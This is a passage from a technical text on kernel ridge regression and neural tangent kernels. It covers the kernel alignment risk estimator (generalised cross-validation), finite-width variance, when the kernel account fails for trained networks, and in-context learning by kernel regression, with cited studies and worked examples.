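The predictions at the training inputs are Sy, with S = K(K + δI)⁻¹. The training errors are therefore y − Sy = δ(K + δI)⁻¹y, and their mean square is

training error = (δ²/n)·yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y.

To relate this to the test error, leave out example i, refit, and let f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) be the new prediction for the missing label. Putting the example back with f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) as its label would not change the fit, which already passes through that value. Changing the label from f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) to yᵢ then moves the prediction at xᵢ by Sᵢᵢ times the change in the label. Hence

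yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) = (1 − Sᵢᵢ)(yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

The last factor is the test error on example i of a predictor trained without that example. Each training error is this test error multiplied by 1 − Sᵢᵢ. The average of 1 − Sᵢᵢ over the training set is (δ/n)·tr(K + δI)⁻¹, where tr denotes the trace.

The conservation of learnability connects this average to the effective ridge κ. For a given training set, the learnabilities add up to tr S = n − δ·tr(K + δI)⁻¹. The equation that defines κ makes the average learnabilities add up to n − δ/κ. Comparing the two gives

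κ ≈ 1/tr(K + δI)⁻¹,

so the average factor is about δ/(nκ). If the individual factors are all close to their average, then

expected training error ≈ δ²/(n²κ²) × expected test error.

In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) obtained this relation by approximating the training and test errors separately. Both depend on the unknown target, but this dependence cancels in their ratio.

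Since κ is never below δ/n, the expected training error is at most about equal to the test error. The two errors are nearly equal when the ridge is large, because κ is then close to δ/n. With a small ridge, κ stays near its ridgeless value and the training error can be far below the test error. Simon and colleagues use these two regimes to explain why networks early in training often have the same test error whether their training set is large or small. Early stopping acts like a large ridge, and more data then hardly changes κ if δ/n stays the same.

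### The estimator

Dividing the training error by the square of the average factor cancels δ² and gives an estimate of the test error:

n·yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (tr(K + δI)⁻¹)².

Jacot and colleagues named this expression the *kernel alignment risk estimator* (KARE). Statisticians have known it since the late 1970s as *generalised cross-validation*. They derived it from leave-one-out cross-validation, which averages the squared errors (yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))², by replacing every Sᵢᵢ with the average of the Sᵢᵢ.

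The estimator still works when the training error is zero. As δ shrinks, the training error and the squared factor both go to zero as δ², and their ratio tends to

n·yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)²,

provided that K has an inverse. A ridgeless predictor fits every label it has seen, but it would not have fitted a label left out of training.

The two training inputs at right angles from earlier sections show the arithmetic. Their kernel matrix K has 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it, with eigenvalues 2.318 and 1.682, so tr K⁻¹ = 0.431 + 0.595 = 1.026. The labels (1, 1) lie along the first eigenvector, which gives yᵀK⁻²y = 2/2.318² = 0.372 and an estimate of

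2 × 0.372/1.026² = 0.71.

For the labels (1, −1), yᵀK⁻²y is 2/1.682² = 0.707, and the estimate is 1.34. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same values. When the predictor is trained on one example, its prediction for the other is 0.318/2 = 0.159 times the training label. The squared error is therefore (1 − 0.159)² = 0.71 if the two labels are equal and (1 + 0.159)² = 1.34 if they are opposite.

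A small ridge barely changes the result. With δ = 0.01 and the labels (1, −1), the training error is 0.000035 and the squared factor is 0.000026, so their ratio is again 1.34.

This two-point example only illustrates the arithmetic. If the target is 1 everywhere and the inputs are uniform on the circle, the predictor fitted to (1, 1) has a test error of 0.41, while the estimate is 0.71.

### Conditions for accuracy

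The proofs must show that the estimate is close to the test error for large n, even when the training error is much smaller than the test error. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) points out that earlier analyses did not cover this case. The original analyses held the inputs fixed and assumed conditions that make the training and test errors nearly equal. The bounds of Jacot and colleagues are informative only if δ is at least the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, in which case the test error is at most about four times the training error.

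Wei and colleagues proved that, if a standard law for large random matrices holds, the estimator approaches the eigenvalue formula for the test error even when the gap is large. They could not check this law directly on real data, but they tested one of its consequences, that yᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y depends on n and δ only through κ. When they plotted this quantity against the estimate of κ for several training set sizes, the curves almost coincided.

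Misiakiewicz and Saeed extended the guarantee to δ = 0 under the conditions they used to prove the eigenvalue formulas. With high probability, the ratio of the estimate to the test error is close to 1 for all ridges in a range that starts at zero, so the ridge with the lowest estimate has nearly the lowest test error in that range.

### Tests on real data

Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on distinguishing 7s from 9s in MNIST, with 2,000 training images, and on separating signal from background in the Higgs particle-physics data, with 1,000 training examples. Both tasks used labels 1 and −1. They tried the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and a variant of the Laplace kernel, with many kernel widths and ridges, and measured the test error on 1,000 further examples. The estimates from individual training sets were close to the measured errors. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images,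 the estimates were still accurate on average.

With 200 MNIST images, the kernel width and ridge with the lowest estimated error also had the lowest measured error. Four-fold cross-validation led to the same settings, but it requires refitting the predictor for each fold. A third common method, which uses the settings under which a Gaussian process makes the labels most probable, gave ridges that were too large.

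Wei and colleagues tested the estimate on kernel regression using the empirical NTKs of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. One network had random weights, and the others were pretrained on ImageNet. For each kernel, they varied the ridge and the number of training examples and compared the estimate with the measured test error. More than 90% of the estimates were within both 0.09 and 9% of the measured error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. Agreement was nearly perfect for large ridges and slightly worse for small ones.

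They also compared the estimator with two simpler predictors of test error. One uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and two constants, which they fitted to the measured errors. The other is the norm of the fitted function divided by √n, a quantity that appears in many theoretical bounds. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the measured error.

| Network and data | Estimator | Eigenvalues only | Norm only |
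|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, Flowers-102 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm has the wrong sign. In ridgeless regression it grew faster than √n while the test error fell.

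The trace of K⁻¹ also gives an estimate of how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If they fall as i^(−a), the ridgeless κ falls as n^(−a), so tr K⁻¹ grows as nᵃ. This is more reliable than estimating a from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which converge slowly. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues found a = 1.48 with random weights and 1.26 after pretraining. Slower decay keeps κ higher, which by itself would increase the bias. But with the best ridge, the test error fell as n^(−0.124) for the pretrained kernel and only as n^(−0.014) for the random one, because pretraining moved more of the target's power into the leading eigenfunctions.

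### Training a kernel with the estimator

The estimator is a smooth function of the kernel matrix, so gradient descent can minimise it. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, adjusted a network's weights to minimise the estimator, computed with the network's own empirical NTK, instead of the network's training error. They then made predictions by kernel ridge regression with the resulting kernel. For comparison, they trained the same networks in the ordinary way and also ran kernel regression with the NTK taken after training. (Whether such after-training kernels explain how networks perform is a separate question.)

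Kernels trained on the estimator averaged 85.5% accuracy on 121 small classification data sets, compared with 85.1% for after-training kernels and 79.4% for ordinary networks. Schwab and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over a grid of settings for both kernel methods, so those two figures are somewhat optimistic, and the difference between them is small. In regressions on artificial data with 1,000 examples and ten input dimensions, the kernels trained on the estimator had the lowest test error in every setting, followed by the after-training kernels.

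The guarantees above don't cover either use, because they assume a kernel chosen without reference to the training labels. A kernel that has adapted to the labels can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 100 labels are fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and training produces the kernel matrix yyᵀ. With δ = 1, the estimate is 0.0001, although no predictor can have an expected error below 1 on new coin flips. Schwab and colleagues leave guarantees for their method to future work. Until then, measuring the error of a kernel trained this way requires separate test data.

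### Limits of the estimate

The estimator also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the test distribution. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the estimate still measures error on the training distribution. Repeated examples can make the estimate too low. If every example appears twice with the same label, leaving one out leaves its copy in the training set, and the estimate approaches zero as the ridge does, whatever the real test error is.

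The estimate is a single total, but a second formula splits off part of it. Differentiating tr(K + δI)⁻¹ ≈ 1/κ with respect to δ, and using the fact that κ changes at the rate E0/n, gives

E0 ≈ n·tr(K + δI)⁻² / (tr(K + δI)⁻¹)².

This requires no labels. Dividing the estimated total by E0 leaves

B + σ² ≈ yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / tr(K + δI)⁻²,

which Jacot and colleagues also derived. The difference between the total and this quantity is the variance over training sets.

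The full bias and the label noise remain combined, and Wei and colleagues show why the training data alone cannot be used to separate them. They add a coordinate to each input that contains the noise in its label, multiplied by a tiny number. The new target function divides this coordinate by the same number and adds the result to the original target, so the labels are an exact function of the inputs. As the number goes to zero, the ridge predictor approaches the one for the original noisy problem. A simple target with noise and a complicated target without noise can therefore produce the same data. Repeated measurements of the label at the same input would reveal the noise, but most data sets do not include them.

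For a wide network with a random starting function f₀, one can replace y by y − f₀(X) in the estimator, because the network in effect learns f* − f₀. Averaging over starting functions adds

n·tr(Q(K + δI)⁻²) / (tr(K + δI)⁻¹)²

to the estimate, which is an estimate of the initialisation term. In the two-point example it equals 0.924, the exact value found earlier for one training input at right angles to the test input.

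### Measuring the terms by retraining

Repeated training measures the terms directly, without assuming a fixed kernel. The procedure trains two networks, multiplies their errors at each test input, and averages the products over test inputs and many such pairs. If the two runs share no sources of randomness, their errors are independent at each input, and the average product is the full bias B. If they share some sources, the average also includes every variance term that involves only those sources. The last column of the table gives the values for the random-feature model from an earlier section, at width m = 2n.

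| Shared by the two runs | Average product of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0.052 |
| Training inputs | B + V_X | 0.074 |
| Inputs and label noise | B + V_X + V_ε + V_Xε | 0.159 |
| Inputs and starting weights | B + V_X + V_P + V_PX | 0.303 |
| Everything | Expected test error | 0.587 |

The second row is the average fixed-input bias. Subtracting it from the third row gives the noise term, 0.085, and subtracting it from the fourth gives the initialisation term, 0.229. The remaining 0.199 of the test error comes from the interaction between the starting weights and the label noise, an interaction that is zero at infinite width.

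Training with two sets of inputs, two draws of the noise for each and two sets of starting weights gives eight networks, which is enough for at least one pair in every row. More repetitions reduce the scatter in the estimates. Multiplying the errors of paired networks is better than squaring the error of an average prediction, because the squared error overstates the bias by the variance divided by the number of independent runs.

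With real data, two practical problems arise:

- Training sets drawn from one limited pool overlap, so runs that should share nothing have some examples in common. This usually makes the bias look too large and the variance too small. Disjoint training sets avoid the problem but require more data.
- Nobody can redraw the noise already in the labels. One can add artificial noise of known variance, as Canatar and colleagues did, but the original noise then counts as part of the target. If the test labels are noisy as well, every row of the table rises by the variance of their noise. The differences between rows stay the same, so the variance terms are still measurable, but the bias is not.

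Refitting a kernel regression takes little compute. Jacot and colleagues fitted a Gaussian kernel predictor to 500 training sets drawn from a one-dimensional function to find the predictor's mean and spread. Doing the same with a network requires a full training run for each training set.

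## The added variance of networks of finite width

The formulas that predict bias and variance from the kernel's eigenvalues use the infinite-width kernel, which is the same for every set of starting weights. At finite width m, the kernel depends on the random starting weights, so two networks linearised and fitted to the same data make different predictions even after we subtract each network's starting function f₀. This adds variance to the test error and shifts the average prediction.

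### From a random kernel to a random prediction

For a network of finite width m, we can write the kernel matrix as K + G/√m, and the column of kernel values between the training inputs and a test input x as k(x) + g(x)/√m. K and k(x) come from the infinite-width kernel, and G and g(x) are random. In a two-layer network, the kernel is an average over m independent hidden units, so G and g(x) have mean zero and a typical size that does not depend on m. Each kernel value therefore has a variance of order 1/m. In deeper networks, the mean of the kernel can also shift by an amount of order 1/m.

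Let w = (K + δI)⁻¹k(x), α = (K + δI)⁻¹y and h = g(x) − Gw. Expanding the ridge formula in powers of 1/√m gives

f̂ₘ(x) = f̂(x) + hᵀα/√m − hᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹Gα/m + smaller terms,

where f̂ is the infinite-width predictor. The first correction averages to zero over starting weights and has variance v/m, with v = E(hᵀα)². The second has an average of s/m, with s = −E[hᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹Gα]. If e = f̂(x) − f*(x) is the error of the infinite-width predictor, the expected squared error at x is

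e² + (v + 2es)/m + smaller terms.

The term v/m is the added variance, which is never negative, and 2es/m is the change in the squared bias, which can be negative. Without a ridge, h is zero at a training input and both terms vanish, because every network fits the label there.

The two-layer ReLU kernel with one training example shows both effects. Suppose the label is 1 and the test input is orthogonal to the training input. The prediction is the kernel between the two inputs divided by the kernel of the training input with itself. At infinite width, this is 0.318/2 = 0.159. At width 100, the numerator has a standard deviation of 0.095 and the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.35. Averaging over the Gaussian weights gives v = 1/4 − 1/(2π²) = 0.199 and s = 1/(2π) = 0.159. The predictions at width 100 therefore have a standard deviation of √(v/100) = 0.045 and a mean of 0.159 + s/100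 = 0.161.

Suppose the target is 1 at the training input and 0 at the test input. Reducing the width from infinity to 100 then raises the expected error from 0.0253 to 0.0278, and four fifths of the increase is variance. If the target is 1 at both inputs, the infinite-width prediction is far too low. The mean prediction is slightly higher at width 100, which lowers the squared bias by more than the variance adds, so the expected error falls from 0.7070 to 0.7063.

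Finite width therefore does not always increase the error, but it does so reliably once the infinite-width predictor is accurate, because e is then small and v dominates. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise with the same expansion. When the infinite-width error is of order 1/m or less, the shift in the mean changes the error by at most order m^(−3/2), while the variance adds a term of order 1/m.

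### Parameters per training example

The expansion assumes a fixed training set and a large m. It does not determine how large m must be as n grows, because both corrections contain the inverse of K + δI. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, answered this question for two-layer networks in which only the hidden weights are trained. Such a network has md trainable parameters, and training the output weights would add only m more. The inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, and the target can be any function with a finite average square.

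For one training set and one set of starting weights, they split the test error into

bias + variance − 2 × (cross term).

The bias is the error of the predictor fitted to noise-free labels. The variance is the average square of the predictor fitted to the noise alone. The cross term is the average product of this noise fit and the part of the target that the noise-free fit misses. Averaging over the label noise would remove the cross term, but the result describes a single training set, so the cross term remains. The split follows the label-noise convention, so errors caused by the random kernel count as bias.

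Montanari and Zhong proved that, with high probability, each of the three terms is close to its infinite-width value once md exceeds n by a power of log(md). The bias differs by at most η times the target's power, and the variance by at most η times σ², where

η = √(n/(md)) up to logarithms.

The result holds with or without a ridge. The first step of the proof is to show that each eigenvalue of the finite network's kernel matrix is within a factor 1 ± η of the corresponding eigenvalue of K. The number of parameters per example therefore matters, not just the width. The threshold is nearly the best possible, since a linearised network with fewer than n parameters cannot fit n arbitrary labels.

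In simulations with 20 input dimensions and noisy labels, the test error of ridgeless regression became very large where md was close to n. For training sets of 46, 444 and 4,304 examples, it fell quickly to the infinite-width value as md increased further.

The bound is weaker than it looks, because it limits the absolute change in an error that itself shrinks with n. One example is a ReLU network with no ridge, fitted to a linear target of power 1 with σ² = 0.25, d = 500 and n = 4,000. Montanari and Zhong's infinite-width formulas give a bias of 0.0168 and a noise term of 0.0266, for a total of 0.0434. At width 1,000, η is 0.09 even without the logarithms, so the bound allows a change larger than the whole error. Yet in their simulations with this n and d and up to 1,000 hidden units, the finite networks matched the theory closely. They note that the bound is negligible relative to the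 error only if (n/d)³ is much smaller than m, and they leave open what the best possible bound is.

Part of the gap exists because the bound applies to a single set of starting weights, for which the error can change by an amount of order 1/√m in either direction. These changes average to zero over starting weights, which leaves the terms of order 1/m in the expansion.

### Fluctuations in fully trained networks

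Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, predicted how this variance shrinks in trained networks as the number of parameters N grows. In a network with a fixed number of hidden layers, two or more, N grows as m². The outputs should fluctuate over starting weights by about N^(−1/4), or 1/√m, and the test error should exceed that of the average predictor by about N^(−1/2), or 1/m.

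Their argument starts from the kernel's fluctuation at initialization, which in wide networks is larger than its change during training. This fluctuation is of order 1/√m and causes fluctuations of the same order in the outputs. For squared loss, the excess error is the variance of these outputs.

For classification, they give a heuristic argument for the same rate. A small fluctuation in the output moves the boundary between the two predicted classes. If the average boundary is close to the best one, a small shift changes the test error only in proportion to the square of the shift.

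They tested this by training networks with five hidden layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 images reduced to their first ten principal components. They used a squared hinge loss, which stops penalising an output once it has the right sign and is large enough. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training set, their average test error over 20 random starts fell slowly as they grew. Averaging the outputs of the 20 networks made the error nearly constant over the same range, so most of the benefit of size came from lower variance. The excess error fell as N^(−0.42), compared with the predicted N^(−0.5). A fit that includes the next correction term gives an error rate of 5.9% at a million parameters and 5.4% at infinite size.

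The outputs of these networks included their random function at initialization. Geiger and colleagues report that subtracting it did not change the results qualitatively, which they expected because their training set was large.

In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer had average accuracies between 67% and 72%, and the widest, with up to 2,048 channels, reached about 77.5%. But averaging the outputs of 20 networks with 64 channels gave an accuracy of 80.7%, the best result at any width. If width only reduced variance, averages of wider networks would have done at least as well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the kernel changes during training, which does not happen in a linearised network.

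### When kernel variance overtakes the bias

More training data lowers the infinite-width error but may not lower the variance caused by the random kernel. Atanasov and colleagues measured where this variance becomes the larger part of the error. Their targets were polynomials of degree 1 to 4 in a single projection of a ten-dimensional input, without label noise. They used ReLU networks, most with two hidden layers, and subtracted each network's starting function from its output. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, one for every combination of 20 training sets and 20 random starts.

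At width 1,000, lazy networks (those whose kernel stayed nearly constant) always had a higher test error than infinite-width kernel regression. The gap widened as n grew, and eventually the networks' error levelled off while the infinite-width error kept falling. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks removed most of the gap.

Averaging over training sets, by contrast, hardly helped. Most of the variance must therefore be V_P, the part due to the starting weights alone, rather than the interaction term V_PX that dominates at the interpolation threshold.

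The crossover point follows from comparing two rates. On this task, the infinite-width error falls as 1/n², and the kernel variance adds an error of order 1/m. The two are equal when n is of order √m. Atanasov and colleagues defined the crossover as the n at which half the error is variance over starting weights, and found that it grew roughly as √m in their experiments. If the infinite-width error falls as n^(−β) instead, the crossover should be at about m^(1/β). With both constants set to 1, this gives:

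| Infinite-width error | Crossover | n at width 100 | n at width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | √m | 10 | 100 |
| 1/n | m | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/√n | m² | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Realistic tasks often have β below 2, so variance should begin to dominate later on them than on these polynomials. The calculation also assumes that v stays roughly constant as n grows. The expansion does not guarantee this because it holds n fixed. The levelling off was observed empirically for training sets of up to 10,000 examples.

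Networks with a smaller output scale, whose kernels changed more during training, reached the crossover at a larger n and levelled off at a lower error. For some intermediate n, they also did better than the infinite-width kernel.

Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether kernel variance could account for the errors of these networks. They took each network's empirical NTK at the end of training and used it for kernel regression on the same data. The test errors closely matched those of the networks at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, for both lazy and strongly changing kernels. The variance of the trained networks can therefore be studied as the variance of their final kernels. However, the final kernel is known only after training, so this approach cannot predict the error beforehand.

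### Averaging outputs and averaging kernels

Averaging the outputs of M networks divides the variance v/m by M but leaves the shift s/m in the mean prediction. Averaging their kernels before doing a single regression reduces both. For linearised two-layer networks, this is because the average of M kernels of width m is exactly the kernel of one network of width Mm. In the example with one training input, suppose we have 20 networks of width 100. Either method gives a variance of 0.0001, but the mean prediction is off by 0.0016 when we average outputs and by 0.00008 when we average kernels.

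Atanasov and colleagues compared the methods on a linear target with ReLU networks of width 100, using the kernels at the end of training. Averaging kernels gave the lowest test error. Averaging outputs also improved on a single network, but by less. A third method averages the features that the kernels induce on a fixed set of basis functions, and it did about as well as averaging kernels. The differences were large for lazy networks and negligible for those whose kernels had changed most. Averaging kernels is less practical because the regression needs an n by n matrix, whereas averaging outputs needs only the networks.

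### Correcting the expected test error

Including the terms of order 1/m makes it possible to predict the average error of finite networks, not only its rate of convergence. Kim (2026) does this in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* for networks with frozen random hidden weights and a trained output layer. The average is over the hidden weights, with a fixed training set, noiseless labels, and a positive ridge δ.

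Kim expands around the exact mean of the kernel at width m, not around its infinite-width limit. Let K̄ and k̄(x) be the means of the kernel matrix and of the column of kernel values, let Δ and η(x) be the random deviations from them, and let R = (K̄ + δI)⁻¹. To first order, the prediction at x changes by a − b, where

a = η(x)ᵀRy, b = k̄(x)ᵀRΔRy.

Here a comes from the random kernel values between x and the training inputs, and b from those among the training inputs. With e(x) now the error of the predictor k̄(x)ᵀRy, the expected test error is the sum of two parts, up to terms of order m^(−3/2):

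mean-kernel part = average over x of e(x)² + E[a²],

covariance correction = average over x of E[b²] − 2E[ab] + 2e(x)c(x),

where c(x) = E[k̄(x)ᵀRΔRΔRy − η(x)ᵀRΔRy] is the shift in the mean prediction. The term E[a²] is variance, but it belongs to the first part because Kim's baseline uses the exact averages of products of kernel values. The mean-kernel part is therefore not simply the error of the average kernel.

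The term E[ab] and half of the shift c(x) depend on how the two kinds of fluctuation vary together. Kim proves that no formula based only on the labels and the kernel's mean and covariance at the training inputs can determine these quantities. Two random-feature models can agree at every training input and still differ at a new one.

The tests used 32 training points on a line, three targets, tanh and ReLU features, and widths from 256 to 2,048. With δ = 0.1, the mean-kernel part alone differed from the measured averages by an amount that fell as 1/m. Adding the covariance correction reduced this discrepancy by a factor of at least 10 in all 126 comparisons, which covered the training error, the test error and the difference between them. The median reduction was at least 72-fold. When Kim left out the terms that link the two kinds of fluctuation, the correction moved the predicted test error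 away from the measured average.

The size of RΔ, the kernel's fluctuation after multiplication by the inverse matrix, predicted the correction's accuracy better than width alone. It must be well below 1 for the correction to be accurate, but a small ridge can make it large even in a wide network. With δ = 0.001, it exceeded 1 in every random draw for at least one of the widths, but with δ = 1 it never did.

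The same algebra should apply to the empirical NTK at initialization, with the gradients as the frozen features, if the kernel's fluctuations satisfy Kim's conditions. The experiments did not test this case.

### How much width is enough

In many comparisons, the infinite-width theory describes even quite narrow networks well. Simon and colleagues tested their eigenvalue formulas mainly on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. They repeated one of these experiments at widths from infinity down to 20 and found good agreement even for the narrow networks, probably because the infinite-width error was still large compared with the added variance. The agreement is compatible with the levelling off that Atanasov and colleagues saw, which occurs when the infinite-width error is very small.

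Widening a linearised network without a starting function improves its test error by reducing the variance over starting weights, which falls as about 1/m once the number of parameters is well above n. The error then approaches that of the infinite-width kernel, which depends on the data, the ridge and the target but not on m. If a network's error is 10% above this limit, extra width can lower it by at most about 9%. Reducing it further requires better data or a more suitable kernel.

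The width needed to stay that close depends on n. If the infinite-width error falls as n^(−β) and v stays constant, m must grow as n^β, so for β = 2, doubling the data requires four times the width. With label noise and no ridge, the infinite-width error may stop falling, but m must still grow to keep the number of parameters well above n.

Making the network wider also does not remove the initialisation term. In the example with one training input, subtracting the network's starting function removes a variance of 0.924, which is over 400 times the 0.002 that the random kernel adds at width 100.

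## How well the kernel account describes trained networks

The formulas for bias and variance bear on deep learning through an argument with three premises:

1. A wide trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with a kernel that training does not change.
2. The expected test error of kernel regression splits into a bias and a variance that depend on the kernel's eigenvalues and the target.
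3. On the tasks where networks do well, both terms are small.

If all three premises hold, wide networks generalise because their targets lie in the leading eigenfunctions and the label noise spreads thinly over the rest. Premise 2 is a theorem under known conditions, and premise 3 can be checked for each task. Theorists have proved premise 1 only for squared loss, small steps, and a width that grows while the training set, depth and initialisation stay fixed.

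Premise 1 can fail to different degrees in ordinary networks. A network may disagree with the kernel predictor at individual inputs but have the same average error, or its average error may differ but still be higher on the same tasks. The kernel explanation requires at least that the average errors match. If they don't, researchers can still measure the network's bias and variance by training it repeatedly, but the eigenvalues of the initial kernel no longer explain them.

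### Targets with one hidden direction

The kernel account fails most clearly on targets that depend on the input only through one unknown direction u, so that f*(x) = g(uᵀx). The initial kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, so it needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a degree-k polynomial of isotropic d-dimensional inputs. A network that changes its hidden weights can find u first and then fit a function of one variable.

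The first gradient step shows how. Let the inputs be uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so that each coordinate is nearly a standard Gaussian z, and let

g(z) = z + (z³ − 3z)/√6,

whose linear and cubic parts each have power 1. Take a two-layer ReLU network whose output starts at zero. The first step moves the hidden weights wⱼ along

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples with wⱼᵀxᵢ > 0,

multiplied by the output weight aⱼ. About half the examples satisfy the condition, and yᵢxᵢ averages to u, because g(z)z averages to 1. The sum is therefore about u/2 plus random scatter. Without label noise, the scatter has a squared length of about d/n, so the cosine of the angle between the step and ±u is about

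0.5/√(0.25 + d/n).

With d = 100, this cosine is 0.45 for 100 examples and 0.98 for 10,000, compared with typically 0.1 for a random direction. All the hidden units turn towards u or −u. If the step is large compared with the starting weights, the new kernel compares inputs mainly by their position along u.

With 10,000 examples, a predictor that used only the direction of this first step could reduce the error to about 0.15, and further steps would improve the direction. A kernel without a preferred direction can recover on average at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6%, of the cubic part's coefficient, because there are 171,600 harmonics of degree 3 in 100 dimensions. Its error is therefore at least 0.89, whatever the depth, activation function or ridge.

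The reduction in examples depends on g. If g(z)z averages to zero, the leading signal in the first step vanishes. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2021) analyses a single unit that already has the right function g and learns the direction u from fresh examples. Let s be the lowest degree at which g has a nonzero component. Up to logarithmic factors, learning u takes on the order of d examples for s = 1 or 2, and d^(s−1) for larger s. The example above has s = 1, so finding the direction takes on the order of d examples, compared with the d³ that the kernel needs for the cubic part. For a purely cubic g, the reduction is smaller, from d³ to d².

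This is consistent with the theorem behind premise 1. In the infinite-width limit of the NTK parametrisation, each unit's weights move too little to turn towards u, so the network is as inefficient as regression with its kernel.

### Depth, initialisation and the ranking of tasks

The theorem also does not specify how wide a deep network must be. Each layer scales gradients by a partly random factor, and these factors multiply, so fluctuations in the kernel grow with depth. Seleznova and Kutyniok studied this effect in fully connected ReLU and sigmoid networks in 2020. When the initial weights were large enough for gradients to grow from layer to layer, the kernels of sufficiently deep networks varied between random starts and changed substantially during training. When the initial weights were small, the kernel stayed nearly constant, but the networks soon became untrainable as depth increased.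 Deep networks can therefore violate premise 1 at widths that are large enough for shallow ones.

*What Can Linearized Neural Networks Actually Say About Generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) compared networks with their linearisations on many tasks. For some groups of tasks, the linearised error gave the correct order of difficulty even where the linearisation's accuracy was very different from the network's, so a kernel with the wrong error can still be useful. On other tasks the linearised network generalised better than the original network, which overfitted mainly because its kernel changed. The sign and size of the gap in generalisation depended on the architecture, the amount of data and the task, so ranking tasks by the linearised error can give the wrong order.

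### A direct comparison of errors

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the equivalence between trained networks and NTK regression in a setting that should favour it. They drew target functions from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Each of the 50 trials used 1,000 unit-length inputs in 15 dimensions, with two thirds used for training. The networks had hidden layers of 10,000 units and were trained by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002.

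| Predictor | Mean test error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.207 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.192 |
| NTK that generated the data | 0.063 |
| NTK with two hidden layers | 0.063 |
| Initial-output covariance as kernel, one hidden layer | 0.063 |
| Laplace kernel | 0.104 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the corresponding kernels, and their squared errors were about eleven times as large. A second hidden layer lowered the network's error by 7% but hardly changed the kernel's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernels does not hold well in practice.

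The result is evidence against equal errors, but it does not show which assumption failed. The random starting function remains in an ordinary network's predictions, but its contribution is too small to explain the gap. For targets drawn from this Gaussian process, the kernel's squared error of 0.004 is the posterior variance, and the initialisation term cannot exceed it. If the theory held, the network's squared error would therefore be at most about 0.008, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.09.

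Incomplete training is a more plausible cause, because training is already slow along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and the small learning rate slows it further. The network with two hidden layers trained for 6,000 passes through the data, twice as many as the other network, so its advantage may come from longer training rather than depth. Comparing each network with the kernel prediction at the same training time would distinguish slow training from a change in the kernel.

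Liu and colleagues also point out that the initial-output covariance, which describes untrained networks, predicts as well as the NTK, and they question whether the NTK captures training at all. This design cannot settle that question, because the kernel that generated the data has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor on these data, and another kernel with similar leading eigenfunctions will come close to it.

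### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

A fixed kernel is enough for some abilities that seem to require a changing one. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that kernel regression can do a simple version of *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to infer a task from a few examples in their prompt without changing their weights. Many researchers explain this ability by circuits that a network builds during training.

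In this setting, a task is a vector β of d numbers. Each training input is a context of L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = βᵀxᵢ plus noise, and one further input x′. The label is the task's output at x′. All the training contexts come from a pool of T tasks. The best predictor on such contexts *memorises*, which means it averages the outputs of the pool tasks that fit the pairs. A predictor that *generalises* runs ridge regression on the L pairs, which also works for tasks outside the pool.

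A rotation-invariant kernel learns polynomials of the context roughly in order of their degree. At degree 1, it can only apply the average task of the pool to x′. At degree 3, it learns a multiple of

(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀx′.

The inputs have variance 1/d per coordinate, so yᵢxᵢ averages to β/d and its sum over the L examples is about (L/d)β. Multiplied by the right constant, this term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the task vector, whether or not the task is in the pool. Terms of higher degree are needed to tell the pool tasks apart, so the kernel generalises first and memorises later.

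Turnbull and Simon derived the eigenfunctions by assuming that the kernel's coefficients fall quickly with degree, then applied the eigenvalue formulas. For d = 5, L = 7 and a pool of 16 tasks, the predicted errors closely matched those of kernel regression with up to 50,000 contexts. For larger samples, they used lazy random-feature networks. The error on new tasks fell between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ contexts and rose again beyond about 10⁷. In another test, with d = 3 and L = 96, so that L/(L + d + 1) was 0.96, a pool of only four tasks was enough for nearly perfect generalisation because they chose tasks with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network had still not memorised the four tasks after 10⁹ contexts.

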